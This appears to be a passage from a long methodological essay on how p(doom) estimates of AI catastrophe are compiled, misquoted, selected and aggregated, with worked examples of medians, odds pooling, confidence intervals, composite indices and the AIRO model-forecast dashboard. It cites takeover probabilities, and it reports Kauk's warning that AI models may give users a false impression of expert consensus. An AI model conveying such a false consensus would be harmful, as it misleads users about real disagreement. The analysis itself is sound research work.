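Some entries are based on statements that contained no number. Yann LeCun has said that doom is less likely than an asteroid wiping us out, and Wikipedia's table lists him at less than 0.01%. If the comparison is all he gave, someone else supplied the percentage. In that case, Globaia's rule of never inferring a number from strong language would leave him without a dot on its chart. The rule also makes sceptics harder to see, because they often answer with a joke or a comparison.

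### Conditions, revisions and surveys

The researcher Adam Gleave has three rows in AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk*, a table based largely on Aird's database. All three come from one 2019 conversation about the chance that AI causes significant harm.

| Assumption | Gleave's estimate |
|---|---|
| No intervention from AI safety efforts | 60–70% |
| Median safety efforts | 30–40% |
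| Best-case safety efforts | 10–20% |

A list that allows one figure per person could record Gleave's estimate as anywhere from 10% to 70%. AI Impacts marks the middle row as his best guess, which seems right because it is the only row that doesn't assume unusually good or bad efforts.

Other conditions are easier to miss. Wikipedia's table lists Irving's estimate as 50%, and only a footnote explains that it applies if artificial superintelligence is created. Karnofsky's range comes from an exercise that his blog, Cold Takes, calls nearcasting, in which he assumes that transformative AI arrives in a world otherwise much like today's. If someone copies only the name and percentage, both look like unconditional estimates.

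If Anyone Builds It objects that a single figure doesn't show the reasoning behind it. One person may have a high p(doom) because they think the world can't prevent a catastrophe, and another because they think it can but won't. The two would advise governments very differently. A condition field records this difference only if the speaker gave separate estimates for the two cases, as Gleave did.

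Paul Christiano shows how much a compiler's choice of event can matter even when the speaker has been careful. In April 2023 he published a set of estimates, including these:

- 11% that most humans die because of an AI takeover
- 20% that most humans die, from any cause, within ten years of building powerful AI
- 22% that AI takes over
- 46% that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI

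Wikipedia's table lists Christiano at 50%, a rounded version of the last of his estimates. He warned that he might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after, because the numbers only roughly expressed what he believed.

AI Impacts' table, last edited in December 2023, lists him at 10%. That figure is from 2019 and is his estimate of how much worse the future is, on average, because of a failure to align AI. This is an expected loss rather than a probability, so 10% could mean a certain loss of a tenth of the future's value or a one-in-ten chance of losing all of it. The table also marks the 2019 figure as his most recent, although he had given newer estimates seven months before the page's last edit.

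People change their minds, so a database should keep their old figures but count only the latest. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in 2023 that his p(doom) was above 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. Two figures from the same person can also differ because they cover different outcomes. Aaronson's estimate in AI Impacts' table, from 2023, is a 2% chance that the generative AI race plays a central part in human extinction. His 5–50% from October 2026 covers a wider set of outcomes. He may have become more worried, but the difference between the two figures doesn't measure by how much.

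Leaving old figures in AI Impacts' table hardly changes the median. The table has 25 rows from 15 people. Using midpoints, the median of all the rows is 20%, and the median of the 15 rows that AI Impacts marks as current best guesses is 19%. The two are close because the superseded and conditional rows happened to lie on both sides of the middle. The difference could be large in a list that included ten interviews with one very worried person.

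Surveys should be in a separate table from individuals' estimates. PauseAI's list includes AI safety researchers and machine learning researchers as entries alongside individuals. It uses the mean for both groups, while the XPT figures it quotes in a note are medians. If someone took the median of the whole list, more than a thousand ESPAI respondents would count for as much as one blogger. Some people might also be in the list twice, once by name and once as anonymous survey respondents.

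### Following a figure back to the original words

Published reports of the Amodei and Hubinger statements contain several errors, and a compiler who relied on those reports would have copied them.

The Forecasting Research Institute's launch announcement for AIRO said Amodei put the chance of human extinction within the next few decades at 25%, and linked to the Axios report. Amodei mentioned neither extinction nor a date in the words Axios quotes. The extinction reading has some basis, because Axios explains that the p(doom) question is about AI destroying humanity. But TechRadar's *Anthropic's CEO gives 'a 25% chance things go really, really badly'* takes the same words to include badly misused AI and threats to societal systems. Amodei also put the chance of things going "really, really well" at 75%, which leaves no probability for outcomes in between, so he was probably dividing all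 outcomes roughly into good and bad.

This error matters because the institute's next sentence gives the LEAP experts' estimates of an AI catastrophe, which reach only 2% by 2050. Together, the figures suggest that Amodei considers even extinction more than ten times as likely as the experts consider a catastrophe. His actual statement has no deadline and covers a vaguer event, so nobody can calculate how far his estimate is from theirs.

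Wikipedia's table dates Amodei's 10–25% to 17 September 2025, but Axios reports only the 25% from his interview that day. The 10% presumably comes from an earlier statement. The table also dates Legg's entry to May 2025, but the interview it cites took place in 2011. In that interview, Legg was discussing the first year after human-level AI, and he added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

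*Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) quotes Hubinger's statement correctly but then misstates it as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. The date probably comes from Jacob Coxon, the researcher whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post. Coxon had written that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", but gave no probability. If the risk were the same every year, a 10% risk over ten years would be about 4% by the end of 2030. A 10% risk by the end of 2030 would be about 22% over ten years, so the restatement roughly doubles the ten-year risk.

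L'Express made the opposite mistake. It gave Hubinger's ten-year period correctly but attributed the estimate to Coxon and changed "more than 10%" to 10%. In a discussion on the American public television station TPT, the presenter also seems to credit Coxon with "roughly 10 percent". A compiler working from news reports could therefore enter the same estimate twice, under two names.

Two reports of one person's estimate can differ and both be accurate. TechSpot quotes Hinton as giving a 10–20% chance that AI systems "will take over", while The Conversation's *Does AI pose an existential risk?* reports the same range for human extinction within three decades. Hinton has given many interviews and may have said both. But even experts sometimes misquote each other. Hinton once gave Yudkowsky's figure as 99.999%, which *If Anyone Builds It* corrects, calling that degree of confidence insane.

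A compiler can check each of these cases in a few minutes by opening the original post, recording or transcript, finding the number, and comparing the speaker, event and deadline with those in the report. If the original has disappeared, the safest policy is to drop the figure, as Globaia does.

### Who gets onto a list

A list of published estimates can be unrepresentative even if every entry is transcribed correctly, because it leaves out people who never gave a number. In June 2025 the podcaster Lex Fridman discussed p(doom) with Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google. Fridman said his was about 10%, and Wikipedia's table includes him. Pichai called himself optimistic but said the underlying risk was "actually pretty high". He gave no number, so he isn't in the table, although he knows far more about Google's plans than Fridman does.

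Fame also makes a person more likely to be included. The 39 people include two technology journalists, a live streamer and a former head of the Federal Trade Commission. Recording their views is fine, but a reader who sees "the median p(doom)" is likely to assume it summarizes the views of AI researchers.

People with strong opinions are also more likely to volunteer them. At least eight of the 39, or about one in five, have a figure above 70%. In the 2023 ESPAI, no more than about one respondent in twenty went that high. The table also includes several sceptics at or near zero, so selection seems to favour both extremes. This distorts the median less than it would the mean.

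Some evidence on the size of the effect comes from predictions of when AI will reach human level. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that selection should affect public predictions more than survey answers, because surveys are usually anonymous and a much larger share of the people asked take part. It very roughly estimates that the median public statement put human-level AI less than a decade earlier than the median survey answer, which is a fairly modest bias. The bias may be larger for doom, because a high figure attracts far more attention than a date.

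A compiler's choice of sources also affects whose estimates are recorded. bardoonii, who built a collection from AI safety podcasts, acknowledged that guests on those shows already take the problem seriously, and that critics such as LeCun tend to dispute the premise instead of giving a number. Everyone quoted by name with a comment on If Anyone Builds It's page signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority.

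Suppose 900 of a field's 1,000 researchers put the probability of doom at 1% and the other 100 put it at 30%. If one in 100 of the first group and one in five of the second state their figure publicly, a complete and accurate list would have nine entries at 1% and twenty at 30%. Its median would be 30%, although the median researcher's answer is 1%. Reweighting can't correct this, because the compiler has no list of invited people to compare with the entries. The 17.5% from Wikipedia's table is the median for 39 people who made quotable statements.

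## Computing the median and checking it against other summaries

Most people who summarise doom estimates reduce them to one number by taking the median. Another reasonable formula can give a result several times larger or smaller from the same answers. The median is a sensible default, but it can change sharply or stay the same for reasons that have little to do with respondents' opinions. Comparing it with other summaries helps show when this has happened.

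### Ten answers and three formulas

Suppose ten people put the probability of doom at 0.1%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 90%.

With an even number of answers, the median lies halfway between the two in the middle. The fifth answer is 5% and the sixth is 10%, so the median is 7.5%, which nobody gave as an answer. The ten answers add up to 197.1, so the mean is 19.7%.

Another summary, the *geometric mean of odds*, starts by converting each probability p into odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. For n people, the calculation is

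o = p / (1 − p) for each person

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n)

pooled probability = O / (1 + O)

The ten people's odds run from 0.001 to 9. The tenth root of their product is 0.0798, and 0.0798 divided by 1.0798 gives a pooled probability of 7.4%. This is so close to the median only by coincidence, as a few small changes to the answers show.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
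| Original ten | 7.5% | 19.7% | 7.4% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 7.5% | 19.7% | 3.8% |
| 90% becomes 99% | 7.5% | 20.6% | 9.2% |
| One 5% becomes 10% | 10% | 20.2% | 7.9% |

In the second row, the most sceptical person's estimate falls by a factor of a thousand. The median doesn't change, because that person was already below it. The mean falls by only a hundredth of a percentage point, but the pooled odds fall by half. In the last row, one person in the middle changes their estimate modestly, and the median rises by a third while the mean and pooled odds barely move.

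Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, gives a smaller example of the difference between the mean and the pooled odds. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is equivalent to 3.2%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, the mean is still about 5%, but the geometric mean of odds falls to 1.0%. Adamczewski finds the geometric mean theoretically appealing because the arithmetic mean almost ignores this tenfold difference of opinion. But using it is a good idea only if the extreme answers should be taken at face value. Someone who types 0.0001% may have no evidence that favours it over 0.001%, yet in a group of ten that extra zero lowers the pooled odds by about a fifth.

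### Answers of exactly 0%

Odds pooling fails when anyone answers 0%. That person's odds are zero, so the product is zero, and the pooled probability is 0% whatever everyone else answers. Similarly, a single answer of 100% makes the pooled probability 100%, and if a group includes both, the result is undefined. In the XPT, seven superforecasters and experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at exactly 0%.

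An analyst can replace every answer below some floor with the floor itself, and cap high answers in the same way. Statisticians call this *winsorizing*. The result then depends on the floor. If the first of the ten people had said 0% instead of 0.1%, the analyst could report any of these figures:

| Treatment of the 0% answer | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Delete it | 11.5% |
| Raise it to 1% | 9.1% |
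| Raise it to 0.1% | 7.4% |
| Raise it to 0.01% | 6.0% |
| Raise it to 0.0001% | 3.8% |
| Keep it | 0% |

Deleting the answer is the worst option, because it removes the most sceptical person from the group and raises the estimate. The other floors are all defensible, and the answers give an analyst no basis for choosing between them. Adamczewski rejects winsorized odds as a headline result for this reason, but uses them to measure how much the ordinary mean discounts extreme opinions. In ESPAI's forecasts of when AI will reach human level, the mean gave roughly the same results as odds pooling with a floor of 10% and a cap of 90%.

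The same is true of the ten doom estimates. With a floor of 10%, their pooled probability is 19.3%, almost the same as the mean of 19.7%. Reporting the mean in effect treats half the group, the people who said 0.1%, 1% and 5%, as though they had said 10%.

### Choosing a summary for a purpose

The median suits a claim about a typical respondent, and one extreme answer can't move it far unless the answers near the middle are far apart. This matters most on scales with no upper limit. Some ESPAI respondents gave the number of years until there was an even chance that machines could do every occupation. Adamczewski reports that their median answer was 70 years, while the mean was about 784,000 years because a few people entered enormous numbers. Probabilities can't exceed 100%, so one person in a group of ten can move the mean by at most ten percentage points.

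The mean, rather than the median, is the relevant number for calculating an expected loss. If you picked one of the ten people at random and adopted that person's probability, the chance of doom before the pick would be 19.7%, the equal-weight average of all ten beliefs. Suppose the ten people form a committee, and doom would mean losing 1,000 units of whatever it cares about. The members' expected losses range from 1 to 900 units, with an average of 197. Multiplying 1,000 by the median gives only 75, because the median doesn't reflect how high the upper answers are.

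A few people dominate the mean. The 50% and 90% answers contribute 14 of its 19.7 points, while the five lowest answers together contribute 1.2. A committee that relies on the mean assumes that the person who said 90% is as likely to be right as anyone else. If it has reason to doubt that, it should use unequal weights and say so.

Pooling odds has a formal advantage when new evidence arrives. If a laboratory publishes a result that doubles everyone's odds of doom, the pooled odds also double, and the pooled probability rises from 7.4% to 13.8%, whether the ten people update before the analyst pools their answers or the analyst updates the pooled figure afterwards. The order does matter for the mean, which is 26.1% if the ten people update individually but 32.9% if the analyst doubles the odds of the original mean. In practice, people rarely agree on how much a piece of evidence should change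 their estimates, so this property is less useful for doom than for a medical test with a known error rate.

### Pushing a pooled forecast towards 0 or 1

Forecasting researchers have an argument for making a pooled forecast more extreme than the average of the individual forecasts. For example, two engineers think there is a 50% chance that a bridge has a hidden crack. Each runs a separate test and gets a result that is four times as likely if the crack exists than if it doesn't. Each engineer knows only their own result and now estimates 80%. The mean of their estimates is 80%, and the geometric mean of their odds also gives 80%. But someone who knew both results would multiply the two factors of four and get odds of 16 to 1, or 94%.

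The usual correction, called *extremizing*, raises the pooled odds to a power greater than 1. A power of 2 turns the engineers' 4 to 1 into the correct 16 to 1. But if they had both read the same test report, 80% would already be right, and the correction would make the pooled estimate overconfident. The best power therefore depends on how much evidence people share. Researchers can estimate that power from past questions with known outcomes, but there are none for human extinction. People who estimate p(doom) have read many of the same arguments and seen one another's figures, which suggests a power close to 1.

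For the ten answers, a power of 1.5 lowers the pooled probability from 7.4% to 2.2%, and a power of 2 lowers it to 0.6%.

Even the direction of the correction is uncertain. The formula pushes every figure below 50% downwards, which makes sense if people started from an even chance and their evidence lowered it. If two people started at 50% and each moved to 10% on separate evidence, their combined estimate should be about 1.2%. But if they started at 1%, because new technologies seldom threaten everyone, and each moved up to 10% on separate evidence, their combined estimate should be about 55%, since each person's evidence multiplied the odds by 11. Nobody has established which starting point is right for AI, or which one respondents had in mind, so extremizing a doom estimate seems more likely to add an error than to remove one.

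### Two camps

A median describes a typical person only if some people's estimates are near it. If five people say 1% and five say 60%, the median is 30.5%, and nobody is within 29 points of it. As in the adversarial collaboration, one extra person on either side would decide the median, which here would become 1% or 60%. The mean would move only to 27.8% or 33.2%, but nobody holds either of those opinions.

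Adamczewski fitted a curve to each ESPAI respondent's forecasts of when machines will be able to do every occupation. The resulting probabilities for 2080 and for 2100 formed large clusters near zero and near certainty. A single aggregate probability for either year would hide that many respondents were nearly sure machines would have this ability by then, while many others were nearly sure they would not. The curves fill in years that respondents were never asked about, so they may exaggerate the split, though the raw answers were also far apart.

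Estimates of doom seem less polarised. Among the 59 safety leaders surveyed in February 2026, the most common answers were between 20% and 29%, with a smaller cluster at 50% and above, so the median of 25% is close to what many of them said. A histogram shows whether many answers are close to the median, and it takes little space to publish.

A quicker check is to compare the median with the mean. Among ESPAI respondents asked for the chance that machines could do every occupation within 20 years, the median answer was 2% and the mean was 12.3%. The gap shows that a minority gave far higher answers than the rest. This check misses some splits, because two equal groups answering 1% and 60% would have almost the same median and mean.

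### Round numbers

Heaping, the crowding of answers on round numbers, helped to double the median for ESPAI's loss-of-control question. It also means that a median usually falls on one of a few values. AI Impacts lists eight ESPAI medians from 2016 to 2023 for outcomes like extinction, of which six are 5% and two are 10%.

If 51 people in a group of 100 say 5% and 49 say 10%, the median is 5%. If two people then change their answer from 5% to 10%, the median doubles to 10%, while the mean rises from 7.45% to 7.55%.

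The median in the December 2024 ESPAI is close to such an edge. Portfolio reports that 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any version of the extinction question gave at least 10%. If about 15 of them had said 5% instead of 10%, more than half the answers would have been below 10%, and the median would have fallen below 10% too. Readers should not infer much from which side of a cluster of identical answers a median lands on.

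Heaping can also hide a real change in opinion. In the 2023 round, the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 5%. About 58% of respondents gave a probability of at least 5%, and 38% gave at least 10%. The first share could have fallen by almost eight points, or the second risen by almost twelve, and the median would still have been at least 5% and below 10%. Hundreds of researchers could have changed their minds in either direction without moving the median to another round number.

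The share of people above a fixed threshold avoids this problem, because it changes a little whenever a few people cross the threshold. In the journal version of the 2023 results, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. These shares are more informative than the medians, which are all either 5% or 10%.

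Thresholds need careful wording when many answers fall exactly on them. IFLScience's *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which up to 51.4% of respondents estimated "a greater than 10 percent chance". That cannot be right, because the 51.4% comes from the loss-of-control question, which had a median of exactly 10%. If more than half the answers had been above 10%, the median would have been too. The researchers must have meant "at least 10%", as the journal version says. IFLScience also calls the 5% figure the "mean prediction", although the mean was about three times as high.

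Surveys that offer bands produce heaps by design. Instead of taking the midpoint of the median band, as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* does, an analyst who knows how many people chose each band can interpolate:

median ≈ lower edge + width × (half the total − number below the band) / number in the band

If 40 of 89 people chose bands below 40–60% and 20 chose that band, the estimated median would be 40 + 20 × (44.5 − 40) / 20, or 44.5%. The formula assumes that opinions are spread evenly within the band. Many of those 20 people would probably have written 50% if asked for a number, so the estimate is less precise than it looks.

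### Medians do not add up

Some reports give a median for each cause of catastrophe, but adding these medians may not give the median total risk. Suppose three people give the same nonzero estimate of total risk, but each attributes all of it to a different cause. The median for each cause is then zero, and so is the sum.

| Person | AI | Nuclear war | Pandemic | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
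| A | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 10% | 10% |
| Median | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Mean | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 10% |

All three people put the probability of a catastrophe at 10%, but the medians for the separate causes add up to zero. The means add up to 10%. It is therefore better to divide a group's overall risk among its causes by using means, or by having each person divide their own total.

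The XPT superforecasters forecast several causes and, in a separate question, the total. These medians for 2100 come from Hadshar.

| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Natural disasters other than disease | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Sum of the medians | 7.98% | 0.47% |
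| Median for the total | 9.05% | 1% |

For extinction, the median for the total risk is more than twice the sum of the medians for individual causes. Some of the difference may come from causes that the list leaves out, and the figures for pathogens come from a later survey that not everyone completed. Overlap between causes can't explain it, because counting the same disaster twice would make the sum too large. A journalist could calculate two very different figures for AI's share of the extinction risk, neither of which is the share that a typical superforecaster would give. Dividing AI's 0.38% by the sum of the medians gives 81%, while dividing it by the median for the total gives 38%.

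Multiplying medians can also mislead. Three people might estimate the chance that AI systems become able to take over the world, and then the chance that they would do so if they could. If their pairs of answers are 10% and 90%, 50% and 50%, and 90% and 10%, the median is 50% at each step, and multiplying the two medians gives 25%. But the three people's overall estimates are 9%, 25% and 9%, with a median of 9%. Multiplying the means also gives 25%, while the mean of the overall estimates is 14.3%. Working out each person's overall estimate before summarising the group avoids this problem.

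The same caution applies when someone calculates the risk for a period, such as 2050 to 2100, from the medians for its first and last years. The median forecaster for one date may not be the median forecaster for the other, so the result describes the two medians rather than any forecaster's view.

### The disagreement behind a median

The XPT superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.38%, but their answers varied widely. On an ordinary chart, half of the answers form a tight clump just above zero. On a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten, those same answers spread over many orders of magnitude. The highest of the 88 answers was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. At least one superforecaster in ten gave less than 0.00002%, or one in five million.

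People who put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1% and at one in five million agree that it is very unlikely, and both would count as sceptics in any public debate. But the difference matters when comparing AI with other dangers. The superforecasters' median for extinction from natural disasters other than disease was 0.0043%. An estimate of 0.1% makes AI over 20 times as dangerous as those disasters, while one in five million makes it less than a two-hundredth as dangerous.

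The AI experts' answers for 2100 were spread fairly evenly from about one in a thousand to near certainty, apart from two that were far lower. Their answers for 2030 covered roughly ten orders of magnitude. The 15 specialists in general existential risk agreed more closely about 2100, but still differed by a factor of ten or more. So only a few of these forecasters were close to their group's median.

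ESPAI's respondents were also far apart. According to Hanania, the quartiles of the December 2024 round were 1%, 10% and 25%, so a quarter of the researchers put the risk of extinction or disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more. But about three in four put it at 1% or higher, so the quartiles don't quite support his conclusion that the field can't agree on anything. For a decision that depends on whether the risk exceeds 1%, this partial agreement may be the most useful result in the survey.

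The same median can come from a group that hardly disagrees. The 241 language models that Kauk questioned also had a median of 10%, but the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a narrower range than the middle half of the researchers' answers covered. The means did differ, at 10.2% for the models and 18.3% for the researchers. Kauk warns that AI systems may give users the impression of a consensus that doesn't exist among humans.

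The models' estimates also show that a group's spread can change without its centre moving, which someone following only the median would miss. Models released from 5 March 2026 onwards gave estimates no higher than older models did, but their standard deviation, a measure of spread, was 3.4 percentage points, compared with 5.5 for the older models.

Quartiles show how much people disagree, but not how unsure each person is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that disagreement between people and each person's own uncertainty each accounted for roughly half of the total variation across all the questions in LEAP. Even a chart of every expert's best guess would therefore leave out about half of the uncertainty.

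Adamczewski is very confident that analysts should show the range of responses, but has very low confidence that the median is a better aggregate than the mean, although that choice has a large effect on the numbers. For doom estimates, it seems reasonable to follow him and always report the quartiles, along with both the median and the mean.

### A confidence interval for the median

The XPT medians had wide confidence intervals because the groups were small. Calculating a confidence interval for a median requires only the ranked answers and the binomial distribution, which gives the probabilities for coin tosses.

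If the 59 safety leaders were a random sample from a large population, each of them would have an even chance of being below that population's true median. The number below it would then behave like the number of heads in 59 tosses of a fair coin, which lies between 22 and 37 about 96% of the time. If at least 22 people are below the true median, then the 22nd answer from the bottom is below it. If at most 37 are, then the 38th answer is above it. The interval from the 22nd to the 38th answer will therefore contain the true median in about 96 of 100 such samples. For larger groups, the ends are close to these positions in the ranking:

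n/2 ± 0.98 × √n

The safety leaders' quartiles, at about the 15th and 45th answers, were 14% and 50%. The confidence interval for their median must lie inside that range and is probably much narrower. The range from 14% to 50% is not the margin of error, because quartiles measure how much respondents differ rather than how precisely the survey estimates the median. With 5,900 respondents, the quartiles might be the same, but the interval would be about a tenth as wide.

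The coin-toss argument assumes a random draw, so it covers only sampling error. If worried people were more likely to attend the safety leaders' meeting and publish their answers, the coin would no longer be fair. If each respondent had a 60% chance of being above the population's median, the interval would miss that median about 29% of the time instead of 4%. With a 70% chance, it would miss about 86% of the time. This problem could not be detected from the 59 answers alone. The interval also doesn't account for a confusing question or a mistake that everyone in the field shares.

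Because answers heap on round numbers, the interval can stretch from one round number to the next even in a large survey. For the 1,321 people who answered the undated question in the 2023 ESPAI, it runs from about the 625th answer to the 697th. Around 700 people answered below 10%, so the upper end is within a few places of the first answer of 10%. For the 1,489 people in the December 2024 round, the interval runs from about the 707th answer to the 783rd. About 730 people answered below 10%, so the lower end is below 10%, most likely at 5%. Even with nearly 1,500 respondents and no bias, we could not tell from the survey whether the median researcher would say 5% or 10%.

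## Combining sources into one index and following it over time

Governments and international bodies have long used composite indices to compare countries. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains how to build them and describes their benefits and drawbacks. An index is easier to read than a long list of figures, but people may dispute the choice of components and weights. If the builders hide their methods, others can misuse the index to support a policy they already wanted.

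### An index built from four medians

The OECD sets out ten steps for building a composite index. For doom estimates, the hardest are choosing the components, putting them on one scale, weighting them and combining them. The builder should then test how much the index depends on those choices.

The definition of what an index measures should determine which sources it includes. An index of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2100, for example, could include the four groups that have given a median for almost exactly this event: 12% from the XPT's AI experts, 2.13% from its superforecasters, 5% from LEAP's experts and 12.3% from the AI models on the AIRO dashboard. ESPAI doesn't qualify, because its event includes disempowerment without mass deaths. Most published statements don't qualify either, because the speakers left out the deadline or meant something else by doom.

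The four medians are already on one scale, so the builder only has to choose weights and a formula.

| How the builder combines the four medians | Index |
|---|---|
| Mean, with equal weights | 7.9% |
| Mean, weighted by the number of forecasters | 5.0% |
| Median | 8.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.4% |
| Median, leaving out the superforecasters | 12% |
| Median, leaving out AIRO | 5% |

The median is fragile here because the two middle values, 5% and 12%, are far apart. Removing either of the lower sources moves it to 12%, and removing either of the higher ones moves it to 5%, even though no forecast has changed.

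No choice of weights is neutral. Weighting by the number of forecasters gives LEAP almost three-quarters of the index because its panel has 339 members. Weighting the sources equally gives AIRO's four models as much influence as LEAP's whole panel. Either choice is defensible, so an honest publisher would include a table like this one with the index.

The OECD describes a long-running dispute among statisticians over whether to combine indicators into one index. "Aggregators" think a single figure is meaningful and attracts attention, while "non-aggregators" would publish a good set of indicators separately because they consider any weights arbitrary. Globaia takes the second approach with p(doom), showing surveys and individual estimates in separate bands of one chart. For doom estimates, the non-aggregators seem to have the better case, since the disagreement between sources is often the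 most informative thing about them.

### Clocks and scores

Many indices combine quantities measured in different units, so the builder has to convert them to a common scale. One common method, min-max scaling, scores the lowest value in the data as 0, the highest as 100, and the rest in proportion. The OECD illustrates its advice with the United Nations' Technology Achievement Index, whose components include patents, internet access, telephones, electricity and years of schooling. The index uses logarithms for telephones and electricity, so an extra telephone counts for less in a country that already has many. The result is a score for comparing countries, not a probability.

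That mistake is easier to make with an index of AI danger. The AI Safety Clock from the Swiss business school IMD, like the older Doomsday Clock, expresses danger as minutes to midnight. Suppose an invented clock averages three indicators, each scored from 0 (safe) to 100 (dangerous). The capability of the best models scores 60, serious incidents 40 and the weakness of regulation 50. The average is 50, which the clock shows as 30 minutes to midnight. If a powerful new model raises the capability score to 90, the average rises to 60 and the clock moves to 24 minutes.

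A score of 60 doesn't mean a 60% chance of doom. If forecasters had all expected the new model, they would have no reason to change their estimates, but the clock would still have moved six minutes. Suppose governments then tighten the rules and the regulation score falls from 50 to 20. The clock returns to 30 minutes, as though the new rules had exactly cancelled the new capabilities. People who argue over p(doom) disagree about whether regulation can do that, but the builder assumed it can by choosing equal weights.

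A clock can still be a handy summary of events, provided nobody averages it with probabilities or converts its minutes into a percentage.

### The midpoint of two medians

Someone who builds an index from published medians alone can't calculate the median of everyone's answers. Groups A and B have medians of 30% and 5%, and the midpoint of those is 17.5%, but the median of all ten answers is 10%.

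The pooled median is the median of all ten people's estimates, while the midpoint weights each group equally, whatever its size. If group B had 500 members with the same spread of opinions, the pooled median would fall to 5% and the midpoint would stay at 17.5%. That stability is useful when a group's size reflects only how many people the organisers could recruit. But 17.5% isn't the median of any set of people, so a headline such as "the median expert says 17.5%" would be false.

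Means don't have this problem when the groups are the same size. The mean is 30% in group A and 4.2% in group B. The average of those two means is 17.1%, which is also the mean of all ten answers.

### Counting one opinion several times

Combining sources is most useful when each contributes something new. Suppose an index gives equal weight to three sources:

- a survey of 100 researchers
- a list of public statements by five of those researchers
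- a panel of forecasters who read both before answering

The index uses the mean of each source. In the forecasters' answer, their own judgement has a weight of one half, and the survey's mean and the list's mean have a weight of one quarter each. Readers can therefore trace exactly how much each opinion influences the result.

| Whose opinion | Through the survey | Through the list | Through the forecasters | Total share of the index |
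|---|---|---|---|---|
| The five outspoken researchers | 1.7% | 33.3% | 8.8% | 43.8% |
| The other 95 researchers | 31.7% | 0% | 7.9% | 39.6% |
| The forecasters' own judgement | 0% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |

The five outspoken researchers have more influence on the index than the other 95 combined, and each of them counts 21 times as much as a colleague who never speaks in public. The forecasts have a nominal weight of one third, but the forecasters' own judgement makes up only a sixth of the index. If the five each raised their estimate by ten percentage points, the survey's mean would rise by half a point and the index by 4.4 points. All three sources would appear to confirm the trend because all three include the same five people's estimates.

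The builder can reduce the problem by counting each person once and by using forecasts that panellists made before they saw anyone else's. Removing the influence of arguments that everyone has read is harder. The OECD advises builders to look for correlated components and then either correct for the correlation or treat it as a real feature of the subject. Agreement between doom estimates could warrant either approach, because two groups may agree after examining the evidence separately or because one copied the other.

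### AIRO's four forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) is an index of probabilities forecast by AI models. According to the institute's launch post, it uses the four models with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, with only one model allowed per family. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. AIRO runs weekly. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its key sources. The dashboard shows each model's forecast and the unweighted median of the four.

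The models forecast the risk of a general catastrophe, an AI-caused catastrophe and AI-enabled disempowerment, over periods from six months to 2100. They also forecast total harm from smaller incidents such as cyberattacks and human-caused epidemics. The table compares AIRO's launch figures of 10 September 2026 for an AI-caused catastrophe with those of two human panels.

| AI catastrophe | AIRO, September 2026 | LEAP experts, May–June 2026 | XPT AI experts, 2022 |
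|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | Not given | Not given |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 0.35% |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 12% |

AIRO put the probability of a catastrophe from any cause at 1.1% by 2030, 8.5% by 2050 and 19% by 2100. LEAP's experts answered similar questions in the panel's ninth wave and gave 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

The 6% is the median of four models' forecasts, which ranged from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). The middle two must add up to about 12%, and since neither is above 7.5%, neither can be below about 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agreed, and Opus 5 was well below them.

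The index combines only four models' forecasts, so replacing one model can change it a lot. If a model whose forecast matched Opus 5's replaced GPT-6 Astra, the figure for 2050 would fall from 6% to between 3% and 3.75%. If a model whose forecast matched GPT-6 Astra's replaced Opus 5, the figure would rise to between 6.75% and 7.5%. Such replacements are part of the design, because membership follows the capability rankings. A reader who sees the line jump should first check whether the four models have changed.

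The line may also be noisy. Harford, apparently writing about two weeks after the launch, reported AIRO's forecast for an AI catastrophe by 2050 as less than 5%, but its forecast for a catastrophe from any cause as still 8.5%. If both figures were current, the AI forecast had fallen by at least one percentage point in two weeks while the total that includes it had not changed. It is hard to think of news that would cause this, so variation between runs seems more likely.

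The dashboard's thresholds for smaller disasters depend on the dollar value assigned to a life. One threshold is 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which implies $2.2 million per death. If the institute had used $11 million per death, the damage threshold would have been $1.1 trillion, so fewer incidents would have counted and the probability would have been lower. The institute points out that these probabilities are not forecasts of deaths alone.

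#### Evidence that the models forecast well

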